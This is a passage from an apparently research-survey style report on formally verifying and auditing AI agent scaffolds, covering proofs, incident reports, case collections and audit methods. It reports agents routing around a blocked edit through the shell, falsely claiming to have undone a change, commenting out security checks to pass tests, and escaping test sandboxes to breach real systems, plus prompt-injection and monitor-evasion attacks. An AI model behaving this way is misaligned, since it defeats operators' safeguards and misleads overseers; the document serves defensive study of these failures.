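Shivakumar and colleagues also modelled a real change by the app builder Dyad, which raised its free-message quota from five to ten. Their model gave the same limits as Dyad's code when messages succeeded. But the model omits Dyad's return of quota when a message fails, so the certificate covers only part of the application's behavior.

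A written specification can also differ from the formal model. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, designed a memory for agents that hides text from web pages and tools from the main model until someone confirms it. Building the core of the system in Lean forced them to correct their own specification in three places:

- Confirming an item has to create a new copy. Relabelling the original would reveal an identifier that could depend on an attacker's hidden content.
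- When text arrives through the paste channel, the acknowledgment must not go to the main model, because it would reveal that something had arrived.
- One lemma has to allow for a value that the user has both typed and confirmed.

The first mistake would have broken the invariant behind one of the two main theorems, and the second would have made that theorem false. Both are hard to notice in prose because the leak comes from routine bookkeeping, not from the confirmation step that a reader would examine. Jiang and colleagues list ten remaining differences between the Lean model and the paper, including the treatment of interrupted calls, and no machine has checked that the two correspond.

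### Letting a compiler check the agent's code

In TACIT, the system presented in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its actions as a Scala 3 program, and the compiler rejects any program that could break the rules. The compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code can use. A capability is a value that a program must hold to do something, such as read files in a certain folder.

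Secret data reaches the agent's program inside a wrapper. The program can apply a function to the data only if that function holds no capabilities, so the function can't write a file or contact a server. The result stays wrapped too. An agent can therefore have a trusted local model summarise a confidential report without seeing the report or the summary. If the agent prints the summary, the user sees the text and the agent sees asterisks.

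The shop could apply the same idea to approvals. If the function that contacts the payment service required an approval value that only the staff's screen could create, the developer of `refund_items` would get a compiler error instead of creating an unguarded path. The compiler could also stop the agent's program from saving an approval for later, since a capability can be limited to one block of code.

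In 131 trials per model, no secrets appeared in the agent's output when the wrapper was in use. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The wrapper's guarantee relies on the compiler, the runtime and a library of about 1,000 lines. The library's authors can mark a module as safe without having the compiler check it.

### Actions that avoid the check

All of these guarantees depend on complete mediation, which means that every action must be checked before it runs. Moon and Varshney's proof doesn't cover Python code that opens a file directly, and TACIT's compiler can't control an external program once the agent has started it. A developer who forgets to connect a tool to SoundGate creates the same kind of gap, because the tool's actions run unchecked.

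The operating system can turn that silent gap into a visible error. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan configured the network so that a tool could reach only SoundGate. A tool that wasn't connected to SoundGate then failed the first time it tried to contact anything else. File writes and memory shared between programs needed separate restrictions.

Agenra also depends on each tool doing only what its declaration lists, which is even harder to enforce. When Shivakumar and colleagues registered a tool with fewer effects than it performed, the verified core admitted a call that included an undeclared deletion. Shi and colleagues found mismatches between MCP tools' descriptions and their code, which suggests that false declarations would be common in practice.

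*Tether* observes what a command does instead of relying on declarations. It runs the command against a disposable copy of the file system and holds any network requests. It infers simpler actions, such as "copy" or "upload", from the system calls, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows those actions. The Lean proofs cover only what happens after this inference, so if the inference misses an action, the policy never checks it.

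The researchers tested the inference with randomly generated workflows and with an agent trying to get past the monitor. They found gaps, including hard links, which give one file a second name. The attacking agent's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions. This is good evidence that the known gaps are closed, but it comes from only ten tasks and one attacking model.

On recorded runs from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope. The scope excludes background work, database queries, and attacks that are harmful only because of what the agent writes, such as sabotaged code in a file it is allowed to edit. By the researchers' count, 28.2 percent of runs on one benchmark and 22.1 percent on the other would need a language model to inspect their content. The researchers refined the policy using benchmark runs, so it may perform worse on unfamiliar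 tasks.

### True statements that promise too little

A proof can be correct and apply to the running code, yet guarantee less than its readers expect. Moon and Varshney found an example when they had language models write the specifications. They normally withheld the framework's code from the model writing a safety property, so it couldn't just restate what the code did. For comparison, they gave the model the code for an agent that searches documents. The template for safety properties had no field for this agent's main operations, and the model left the nearest equivalent field empty.

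The resulting property was true only because it applied to nothing, as if the shop had proved that every payment on a list has an approval, while its code never put a payment on the list. Dafny verified the specification, which also passed three automatic quality checks. Two of those checks weaken or damage the proof and confirm that verification then fails, but neither tests whether the safety property ever applies. Moon and Varshney propose adding a check for that.

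A condition that is too weak is easy to miss because verification still succeeds, while one that is too strict usually causes a failure that someone investigates. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,460 conditions that a language model had written for 12 workflows and found 36 errors, all of which made a condition too weak. Correcting them didn't change which workflows passed, so the errors did no harm in this sample. However, none of these conditions was a safety rule for a payment or a deletion.

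People also leave requirements out of policies. Agenra's first policy for sending a report required the text to be public, but didn't require it to come from the tool that removes private fields. When the researchers replayed calls recorded from live agents, the verified core allowed five whose text came from another source. The researchers' simple handwritten guard, which had no proofs, rejected all five. They added the missing rule, but the revised policy still accepts an attacker's text if the agent first passes it through the approved tool.

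One of PerMIT's main theorems has a similar limit. Every value that reaches a sensitive tool must be one that the user has typed or has confirmed for that tool, but values confirmed for different calls can be combined in one call. If the shop used this system and a staff member confirmed a $20 refund to Ann and a $640 refund to Bob, the theorem would still allow a $640 refund to Ann, because both "Ann" and "$640" had been confirmed for the refund tool. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Agenra's optional permits are stricter, since each one covers a single exact call and the monitor uses it up before the tool runs.

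SoundGate's guarantee that no action goes ahead twice depends on how the developer identifies an action. If a shop's code created a new identifier every time a run resumed, SoundGate would treat a repeated request for a courier label as a new action. The shop would print two labels without contradicting the theorem.

### Speed and lost tasks

The monitors themselves add little delay, apart from Tether's tracing.

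| System | Added time | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SoundGate | About 1 ms per action | No legitimate action refused in benchmark episodes |
| Agenra | 1.3 to 3.0 ms for a task of 3 to 5 calls, compared with 0.8 to 1.5 ms for a Python version | Completion about the same with and without the monitor |
| Tether | Significant slowdown from tracing, with no figure reported | 74 of 1,590 harmless runs blocked (4.7 percent) |
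| TACIT | Usually under a second to compile a program | Slightly better scores on customer-service tasks, slightly worse on programming |

In TACIT's programming test, the agent solved 41.7 percent of problems, compared with 43.3 percent using ordinary tool calls. In the customer-service tests, at most 7.9 percent of its programs needed another attempt after a compiler error, and the agent usually fixed the error in one or two tries.

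Tether blocked 50 of the 74 harmless runs because the agent edited a protected file when the task hadn't asked for it, though some of those blocks were arguably right. It blocked another 17 because the agent read secret files, often by accident. An agent that searches every file for a word also opens the secret ones, and Tether can't detect whether the agent used their contents, so it restricts what the agent does next. The reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 9.7 percent of the harmless runs and caught 91.6 percent of the attacks. When the researchers gave that model Tether's policy, it blocked 3.5 percent of the harmless runs and caught 89.2 percent of the attacks.

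Writing the specification takes more effort than running the check. Moon and Varshney's pipeline used 1.6 to 3.4 million input and output tokens for each small workflow, but Dafny then verified each path in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Tether's policy has 24 rules plus long lists of exceptions, and a language model helped revise it repeatedly. The researchers compare this with SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, where the security community took about five years to develop practical policies.

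## Incident reports and security advisories

Incident reports describe failures in software that people were already using, whereas tests and proofs are used to check whether a guarantee could fail. Some reports are blog posts by a single developer. Others are security advisories, which are public notices of a fault and usually include the version that fixes it.

### Plugins pinned to reviewed code

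Coding agents can install plugins from online marketplaces. A plugin runs with the same access as the person using the agent, so whoever controls its code can reach that person's files and systems. To guarantee that users run the code that was reviewed, and not a version someone tampered with later, a marketplace pins each plugin to the commit hash of the reviewed version. The hash is a 40-character string that identifies an exact snapshot of the code.

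*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but didn't check that they had installed that version. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore replace the reviewed code, and the agent would install the replacement without the user clicking anything. The marketplace's records would still look correct.

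A marketplace can't fully fix this, because the agent's own software turns the hash into installed code. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as one line that compares the installed version with the pin and stops if they differ. By 21 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixed versions of Claude Code and Codex. Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google had decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

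AIR sells a product that it says protected its customers from the fault, and its headline figure of "millions of agents" counts exposed agents, not attacked ones. But two of the four companies changed their software in response, which is good evidence that the fault was real. People had reviewed the code and the marketplace had recorded the right hash, so an auditor who checked only those two steps would have missed the fault.

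A released fix protects only the people who install it. CyberScoop reports that developers typically wait a week or more before upgrading their coding tools, because new versions often have short-term performance and stability problems.

### Two guards that missed their files

A safeguard can also work as its manual describes and still protect the wrong thing. *Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) describes a training project with two repositories, one for code and one for teaching material, each with a folder called `content`. A permission rule was meant to stop Claude Code from editing that folder in the code repository, but it gave the folder's location relative to the current directory. When a session moved to the teaching repository, the rule blocked the `content` folder there, where the work had to happen, and left the one in the code repository unprotected. A rule that protected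 a file of secrets stopped applying in the same way.

Bell Main discovered this only because the misplaced rule blocked an edit. The agent reported that the program had refused the edit, then made the change through the shell, which the rule didn't fully cover. It did this more than once, and eventually said that it should have asked first. Bell Main had assumed that the refusal came from a content-safety rule, until the agent traced it to the settings file. If nobody had needed the blocked folder that day, the folder that the rule should have covered might have stayed unprotected for months.

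The repair changes one character, but Bell Main held it back until a test could confirm that it works. The new rule depends on where a session starts, and the original problem arose in a session that started in one location and worked in another. The planned test tries to change the protected folder from three locations, using both the editing tool and the shell. A review of the repair also found that some of the project's hooks let actions through when a helper program was missing, and that the agent could edit its own settings and hooks.

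The project's settings did not match its intention. Claude Code behaved as documented, since Anthropic's manual explains how relative locations work. Yan's comparison of CLAUDE.md files with available controls could not have caught the mismatch, because a suitable control existed and was switched on.

In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (October 2026), Markus Eisele describes a hook that covered too few tools. Eisele wanted an agent to edit source code and tests but leave the application's configuration alone, and wrote a hook to reject any edit outside the permitted folders. The agent, IBM's Bob Shell, made the requested changes and the test passed. Eisele then read the list of tool calls and found that neither edit had gone through the hook, because it was attached to the tool that writes whole files and the agent had used the tool that applies a patch.

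The agent had followed the written request, so nothing harmful happened and the result gave no sign of the fault. Eisele extended the hook to four editing tools, though it still didn't cover shell commands. The extended hook then blocked an edit that it should have allowed, because the edit's details were not in the field that the documentation named. The mismatch was obvious at once because the hook blocked any edit it couldn't read. If it had allowed such edits, this second gap would also have gone unnoticed.

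### Test environments with a way out

AI companies test their models' hacking ability on practice targets in closed environments. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached real systems during such tests. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the three cases.

| Company | What the test assumed | What the environment allowed | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
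| OpenAI | Agents could not reach the internet | Flaws in shared internal software gave agents a way out | Removed a compromised server and withdrew its credentials in June, but this did not prevent the later breach |
| Anthropic | Agents worked in an offline simulation | A third party's misconfigured environment had live internet access | Stronger isolation, checks before each test, and monitoring that can block a tool call |
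| Google | Agents worked in a closed environment | The environment had an unintended internet connection | Google said that the affected organisations had been told; it published no technical report |

OpenAI's agents broke through isolation that was in place, while in the other two cases the isolation was missing from the start. A longer configuration check might have exposed the missing isolation, but OpenAI also needed to know whether a capable agent could defeat controls that were correctly in place.

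By 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen agents using internet access they weren't supposed to have. On 27 June, monitoring detected agents probing the network, but nobody stopped the evaluation. In the terms of Wang's study of warnings, OpenAI had detection without enforcement. After an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing. Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the breach the next day.

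In Anthropic's case, the false guarantee also misled the models. The prompt described an offline simulation, and some models treated real systems as part of the exercise. One published a malicious package to the public index of Python software. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. A clearer prompt or a better model might have reduced the harm, but the environment would still have been online.

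Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after a review of 141,006 test sessions. In September it disclosed a fourth, from January, which it had found in sessions the review left out. Anthropic then engaged METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently.

Less is known about Google's case. In May, Gemini gained access to the protected systems of three organisations during tests run by an outside company, Irregular. Google said that the model stopped in all three cases, though only after gaining access. Google reportedly did not disclose the incidents publicly at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. Press reports followed in September. Raftari relies on those reports and on statements from Google and Irregular, so the account of what went wrong is provisional.

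### Broken code and disobeyed text

A complaint that "the agent ignored the rule" can describe two faults. If the rule was a setting that the program should have applied, the program or its configuration is at fault. If the rule was only a sentence in a prompt, the model failed to follow it and no control enforced it. A model that follows instructions more reliably would help with prompt rules but not with the plugin fault, because the agent's installer, not the model, handles the hash.

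*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a case in which an agent disobeyed an explicit written instruction. A developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then said it had undone the change when it hadn't. The report mentions no permission rule that protected the file.

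In another case from Al Hasan and Biswas, an agent got past failing tests by commenting out security logic, which leaves the code in the file but stops it from running. The safeguard had worked until then, so any document that described it became false, and the tests no longer gave a warning. Al Hasan and Biswas rate this as medium severity, below the deletion of thousands of lines of code. Their scale measures damage and repair effort, so it largely leaves out what could happen later in a program that has lost its security check.

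Some cases involve both kinds of fault. Bell Main's rule pointed to the wrong folder, and the agent also worked around a refusal without asking. In other cases, the cause is disputed. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, delete and recreate part of a cloud service before a 13-hour disruption. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI. Both accounts could be partly right, since an agent can make a bad decision that proper access controls would have stopped.

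When a conversation outgrows the model's limit, the scaffold shortens it and can drop a safety instruction. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found this in 28 reports of file damage and classed it as a failure of the model to follow instructions. But the model can't follow an instruction that the scaffold has removed, so a scaffold that always kept safety instructions would prevent this failure without any change to the model.

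A fault in training belongs to neither group. Suppose a company's training software accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model might then learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. As with the plugin fault, the software would have done something its developers hadn't intended. Users can fix a scaffold fault by installing a corrected scaffold, but correcting the training software would not undo its effect on a model it had already trained.

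### Collections of cases

Four research groups have gathered larger collections of public reports, which differ mainly in their sources and selection criteria.

| Collection | Where the cases came from | What the researchers kept | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stop Means Stop* | Public issue trackers of agent frameworks | Direct failures of approval, resume or cancellation controls | 13 |
| Ng and colleagues, incidents | News, research papers, security reports and incident databases, 2016 to January 2026 | Safety incidents involving agents or language models | 52 |
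| Ng and colleagues, false completions | Public cases, with two independent sources for each core case | Claims of success or correctness that known facts contradicted | 32, one of them disputed |
| Zhong and colleagues | GitHub, social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database, February 2024 to March 2026 | Damage to files or leaks of their contents, and flaws that could cause them | 290 |
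| Al Hasan and Biswas | 16,586 GitHub issues from 13 repositories | Unintended harm during ordinary use of coding tools | 547 |

The smallest collection most closely matches broken controls. Khan began with 11 direct incidents, five about several approvals pending at once and six about work that ran again after a pause. Khan then searched the trackers of all six frameworks more widely, read all 130 candidate discussions in full, and added two cancellation failures. Another 24 reports from that search were related but did not show the failure directly. The 13 incidents come from the trackers of LangGraph, its JavaScript version and LlamaIndex. They confirm that users had encountered two of the faults from Khan's laboratory tests, repeated actions and failed cancellations.

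Khan left out one further case because Khan had reported it. When a crash interrupted LangGraph at a certain point, a finished action ran again on one machine but not on another. Several other developers reproduced the repeated action on different systems. A developer who had tested only on a machine where the action did not repeat would have concluded that the control worked.

Ng and colleagues judged that a working safeguard in the scaffold could have fully prevented 40 of their 52 incidents and reduced the harm in 11. They attributed the remaining one mainly to the model's goals. Most of the incidents may not have involved a safeguard that anyone had promised. Ng and colleagues also argue that safety belongs in the scaffold, and they made these judgements themselves. Their collection includes an incident involving Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that had little in common with a coding agent.

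The false completions are relevant because people often rely on an agent's report that a safeguard is in place. Of the 32 cases, 13 involved invented content, eight broken results, five harmful side effects, four partial work and two attempts to game a score. Many came from chatbots, including one in which a lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that a language model had made up. Requiring two independent sources makes the core cases more reliable, but it also favours failures embarrassing enough to reach the news.

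Zhong and colleagues separate the causes most carefully in their study of file damage. They found that the scaffold contributed to 218 of the 290 reports and the model to 168. These add up to 386, so at least 96 reports involved both. In a typical case of overlap, the model would choose a destructive command and a filter would fail to detect it.

Not all 218 reports show an enforcement gap. In 130 of them, the researchers blamed a rigid policy, such as one that let the agent overwrite anything in the project. A policy like that may do exactly what its manual describes. They found a failed guardrail in 147 reports, compared with 56 in which the model didn't follow an instruction. The guardrail failures were of three overlapping kinds:

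- In 77 reports, limits on the built-in file tools did not apply to shell commands.
- In 52, a filter judged a command by its text and missed what the command would do.
- In 41, a sandbox was a poor fit, either because it blocked legitimate work or because it left valuable files exposed.

If these three kinds account for all 147 reports, between 106 and 129 reports involved an uncovered shell or a mistaken filter, which is 37 to 44 percent of the full collection. This range only approximates the number of enforcement gaps, because some manuals state that a rule doesn't cover every shell command. The researchers defined the categories by hand on 100 reports, and an AI agent then labelled all 290 for them to review.

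Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing its effect. In 40 percent of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the lost data was recovered, at least some of it was unrecoverable.

Al Hasan and Biswas found less evidence of failed controls, partly because of how they chose their sources. They started with 19 systems and dropped six frameworks whose trackers mostly contained tool-level and usage problems, because they wanted failures of the underlying models. This suited their question but probably removed many scaffold faults. Three language models then reduced the 16,586 issues to 789, and people confirmed 547 of those as safety failures. They labeled 100 of these, or 18 percent, "authorization bypass", the closest label to a failed control. Zhong and colleagues' figure for failed guardrails is 51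 percent, but the difference is due more to how the two studies selected their cases than to coding agents themselves.

### Why the counts give no rate

The 547 confirmed failures are 3.3 percent of the issues that Al Hasan and Biswas collected. This is a share of complaints, not a failure rate, because people who had no trouble rarely open an issue to say so. The number of public reports depends on four quantities:

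reports = uses × failures per use × share noticed × share reported

In the invented shop's month of 1,000 runs, the agent paid six large refunds without approval, and a manager noticed one. The shop would probably have kept that incident private, so the public count would be zero. A shop with a tenth as many failures would look worse if its manager checked every payment and published the results.

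How often people notice harm depends on the kind of harm. Among Zhong and colleagues' reports where the user's awareness was known, 83 percent of users noticed immediately. This doesn't mean that most harm is obvious, because harm that the user misses enters such a collection only if someone else finds it. In 8 percent of those reports, the affected user never knew. Security researchers reported these cases, most of which involved silent leaks of passwords and keys. A missing log entry or an approval that never happened would be at least as easy to overlook.

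Reporting is also mostly voluntary, for companies as well as users. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, the three companies paid a researcher who had shown how to hijack their agents, but none published an advisory. Users of older versions had no notice that they were at risk. A count of advisories would not have included any of these faults.

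When a company does publish, one notice may cover several faults. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that Anthropic released multiple patches while researchers were disclosing a problem in Claude Code, then assigned a single CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. The plugin fault presents the opposite difficulty, since it could count as one design error, four faulty products or millions of exposed installations.

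*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counted 171 public advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways around coding agents' approval checks for shell commands, 113 of them for one open-source tool, OpenClaw. OpenClaw may have had weaker checks than the others, or more people may have examined it, since popular tools have more users to report problems and attract more researchers. Similarly, a tool may have no advisories because it is safe or because nobody has examined it.

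Comparing products also requires knowing how much each was used, which none of the collections includes. Zhong and colleagues' collection has 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot. Claude Code would have more than three times as many reports per use as Copilot if people had used both equally, but about a third as many if they had used Claude Code ten times as much.

Companies can sometimes supply the missing number from their own records. In its first review, Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test sessions, or about one in 47,000. But most of those sessions may have run in properly closed environments, where this failure could not occur. Calculating a rate for the broken guarantee would require knowing how many sessions had live internet access when the prompt said they were offline, and Raftari's account doesn't give that number.

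## How scaffolds are audited

Most people who rely on an agent can't see its developer's code or records, so they have to judge its safeguards by what the developer publishes. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the public could learn about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries.

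Nine of the 30 agents had no documented guardrails. The developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. The researchers found documented third-party testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Four agents that can work unattended had no documented way for a user to stop them.

Missing documentation doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and only four companies gave substantive comments when asked to correct their entries. The Index found no third-party testing of Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, but the security company Trail of Bits has audited it. Documentation of a test can also be uninformative. HubSpot reports that an outside company penetration-tested its Breeze agents but publishes neither the method nor the results, so a customer can't tell which safeguards the testers examined.

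An August 2026 review of 12 systems by Ng and colleagues, who also collected the 52 incidents, looked for a different safeguard: whether a scaffold requires specific evidence, such as a passing test run, before accepting work as complete. Two of the 12 documented such a requirement. They were GitHub's Copilot agent, which relies largely on the tests that each project already runs, and OSWorld, which is a benchmark and not a product. The evidence is often available, since 11 of the systems keep the output of their tools and nine record file changes, but most systems leave the checking to the user.

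### Tracing a promise to the code

An audit of documented safety properties would start from the documents. For each promise, the auditor would look for:

1. the code that enforces it on every path to the side effect;
2. a test that fails when someone removes that code;
3. a record that the code ran when it should have.

Unlike an ordinary conformance test, the second item also checks the test itself. A test of the shop's approval gate might pass only because the fake payment service rejects every request. If the test still passes after the auditor deletes the gate, it provides no evidence that the gate works. Breaking code on purpose to see whether the tests fail is called mutation testing, and Trail of Bits publishes Mewt, an open-source tool for it.

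The table shows the three steps applied to two of the shop's promises. In this example, the developer has written the card-number filter but has not attached it to the logger.

| Step | Approval above $200 | No card numbers in logs |
|---|---|---|
| Find the enforcing code | `refund_order` has a gate; `refund_items` has none | The filter exists, but the logger never calls it |
| Remove it and rerun the tests | The test of `refund_order` fails, as it should | The filter's own tests fail, which proves little |
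| Check the record | Six large refunds have no matching approval | Nothing shows whether the filter ran |

To check the approval promise, the auditor lists every piece of code that can contact the payment service. This list reveals `refund_items`, which the removal test misses because that tool has no gate to remove. The record check should start from the payment service's list of refunds and look for an approval of each one, because the agent's log omits any refund made while the log disk was full. Those refunds will appear as unmatched even if staff approved them, so someone will have to ask staff whether they did.

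The card rule shows why the choice of code to remove matters. Deleting the filter makes the filter's tests fail, so a hurried auditor might accept them. But the rule holds only if the filter is attached to the logger, which those tests don't check. A better test sends a message with an invented card number through the whole agent and then searches the log for that number. This test fails today because the filter isn't attached. It should pass once the developer attaches the filter, and fail again if anyone detaches it.

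The shop could repeat this test every day to record whether the filter is still running, and add an alert for missing reports, which the healthcare platform's audit lacked.

Sometimes an auditor traces a safety property to a sentence in a prompt and can stop there. Abdo and Brom cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which loops exceeded limits stated only in the prompt, including one that reached 67 iterations against a limit of 30. Abdo and Brom's own workflow is weak at the third step because it saved 38 file inventories from whole rounds of work but none from individual checks. An auditor therefore could not repeat any of the 247 checks and would have only the agent's own verdicts.

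Codex builds a small part of this method into its permission rules. According to Barbaste and colleagues, a rule can include examples of commands that it should and should not match, and Codex tests them whenever it reads the rule file. This would catch a rule that doesn't match the commands it was meant to, but not a code path that never checks the rules.

### Published audits of real scaffolds

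Several published audits carry out parts of this procedure. In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Kwon (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review five short files that deal with permissions and governance in four agent projects: OpenCode, Hermes, Goose and OpenHuman. One of Kwon's categories, similar to an enforcement gap, covers conditions that a comment or type declaration states but the code doesn't enforce, such as a memory's age never being negative. The model reported 12 of these.

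The findings are closer to leads than to confirmed results. The model read the files without running anything. Kwon's four categories add up to 41 findings, but the paper gives the total as 49. A quality engineer who independently read the same files noted eight problems, and the model fully identified two of them. In later tests, Kwon's structured review procedure did no better than a one-sentence prompt.

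In a larger audit, *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for ten security mechanisms in 40 scaffolds for coding agents, using source code where they could get it and documentation elsewhere. Of the 400 combinations of scaffold and mechanism, they confirmed that 205 were implemented and 83 were absent. They could not resolve the other 112, and unresolved cases were more common in closed-source products. About half of the confirmed mechanisms are off by default.

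These totals don't measure protection directly, because one of the ten "mechanisms" is auto-approve, a mode that skips confirmation prompts. An agent is safer with auto-approve off by default. As in Hossain and colleagues' audit of frameworks, the researchers chose the list themselves rather than taking it from each product's documented claims, so a missing mechanism isn't necessarily an enforcement gap.

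In a test similar to the removal test, Zhu and colleagues then ran six of the scaffolds on 23 coding tasks that contained planted attacks, switching nine of the mechanisms on and off in turn. If a mechanism does nothing, the two settings should give similar results.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded, off | Attacks that succeeded, on | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | Score fell by 24.5 points |
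| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | Score fell by 34.0 points |
| Auto-approve | 29.2% | 95.6% | Score rose |

So the first two controls do restrict the agent, but they also considerably reduce how much work it finishes. The test shows less about whether the controls block every route to a prohibited action. In some tasks, another permitted tool or command still allowed an action that a control was meant to prevent. All 2,500 runs also used one model, GLM-5.2, and a model that searches harder for other routes could produce different figures.

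Security companies usually start from what an attacker might achieve. Trail of Bits audited Comet by modelling likely threats and then attacking it, and found four ways hidden instructions could make the assistant expose a user's private email. A successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, whatever the documentation says. The method is less useful for checking documented properties that attackers have no reason to violate, such as the shop's step limit. It also doesn't show whether the product violated its documentation or worked as documented. NCC Group tries to distinguish these two cases in a white paper on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the company's argument that the distinction has often been unclear.

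### Scans and records

Static scanning takes less work, because a program searches the source code for patterns that tend to be dangerous. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of six open-source agent projects that produced 617 findings. The scanner rated 269 of them critical but placed only 134 in its highest confidence tier. The paper calls the total a conservative lower bound on how poorly prepared such projects are for audits. There could be fewer real faults than findings, though, because nobody confirmed the findings one by one.

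The findings are not enforcement gaps either. In 64 percent of them, a tool accepts input from the model without checking it. A general-purpose shell does this by design, and some of the projects are research code, including a benchmark and a simulation of characters in a small town. The developers of these projects may not have promised such a check. The scanner would also miss most of the shop's problems, because it has no rule about refunds above $200.

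After an agent has acted, an auditor depends on its records. Nian and colleagues list five things that the records must establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the policy, who was responsible, and whether anyone has altered the evidence. They also prove that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain, an auditor cannot determine whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds. For example, if the shop's log gives the amount and time of each refund but not who accepted it, the auditor cannot tell whether the approval rule was followed.

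Better records needn't slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a gate that checks each tool call and writes a signed entry about it. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so a later change to one entry breaks the chain. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly stopped 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. The chain covers only calls that pass through Aegis, so a payment that went around the gate would go unrecorded without breaking the chain.

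*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) examines recorded runs to check whether each action stayed within the agent's permissions, whether the agent reached its goal by valid steps, and whether the system was stable. Checking the steps can reveal that an agent accessed a forbidden file even though its final answer was correct. However, like a conformance test, the audit covers only the paths those runs took.

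### Proof that a guardrail ran

A customer of an online agent usually has no access to its records. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a developer to prove, without revealing the rest of the agent, that a particular guardrail ran.

The developer puts a public guardrail program inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose contents the operator can't secretly change. The hardware computes a hash of that program, called m. The private agent is loaded afterwards and runs under the guardrail's control. For a request x and a response r, the hardware signs a document that contains m and

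d = Hash(x, r)

The customer computes the expected m from the published code and d from the conversation. If both match and the signature is valid, the response came from that exact program. Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail, the signed document and the response in 210 simulated attempts, and verification detected all of them.

With this protection, producing a response took 25 to 38 percent longer. The protection also required a server that cost $0.192 an hour (about $140 a month), compared with $0.0104 an hour (about $7.50 a month) for an ordinary one.

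The proof shows that the guardrail ran, but not how well it works. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails in the experiments, recognised only 54 percent of unsafe messages, and the proof would be equally valid for the ones it missed. If the shop's guardrail program checked `refund_order` but not `refund_items`, customers would receive valid proof that the incomplete check had run. Because the guardrail's code must be public, a dishonest developer can study it and design an agent that gets past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

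### Rechecking authority before each action

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a runtime assurance contract, a set of conditions that the scaffold rechecks immediately before a consequential action. If any mandatory condition fails or its result is unknown, the action doesn't go ahead. An approval applies only to the exact version the person reviewed. This would stop the shop from paying an amount that had changed since a manager approved it.

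The main alternative is to add up risk signals and refuse an action when the total reaches a threshold. With signals m that are 0 or 1, weights w and a threshold τ, the rule refuses when

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ ≥ τ

One vendor's published example gives three signals weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and sets a threshold of 0.6 for their weighted sum. No signal can reach the threshold alone, so a change with one serious fault passes if everything else looks fine. Zabolotnii proves that, for signals of this kind, a weighted sum gives the same decisions as a list of mandatory conditions exactly when the threshold is no larger than the smallest weight, provided that each signal sometimes fires alone.

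To test the idea, Zabolotnii constructed 87 faulty file changes like those a coding agent might propose, and 87 harmless ones. The mandatory conditions let through seven of the faulty changes at first and none after a repair, and blocked two harmless ones. The vendor's example settings let through 80 of the faulty changes.

Then a model from OpenAI wrote new cases without seeing the checks or the earlier cases. The conditions let through 35 of these 79 faulty changes. After Zabolotnii removed cases that the checks were never meant to catch and corrected two testing errors, the conditions let through 16 of 62, or 26 percent. The score rule, tuned to its best settings, let through the same 16. Both rules relied on the same detectors, and neither could reject a faulty change that no detector had flagged.

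That drop from a perfect result is another reason to have someone else write the test cases. However, the cases were synthetic, and Zabolotnii has not released the code for the original checks, so nobody else can fully rerun the experiment.

### What an approval record leaves out

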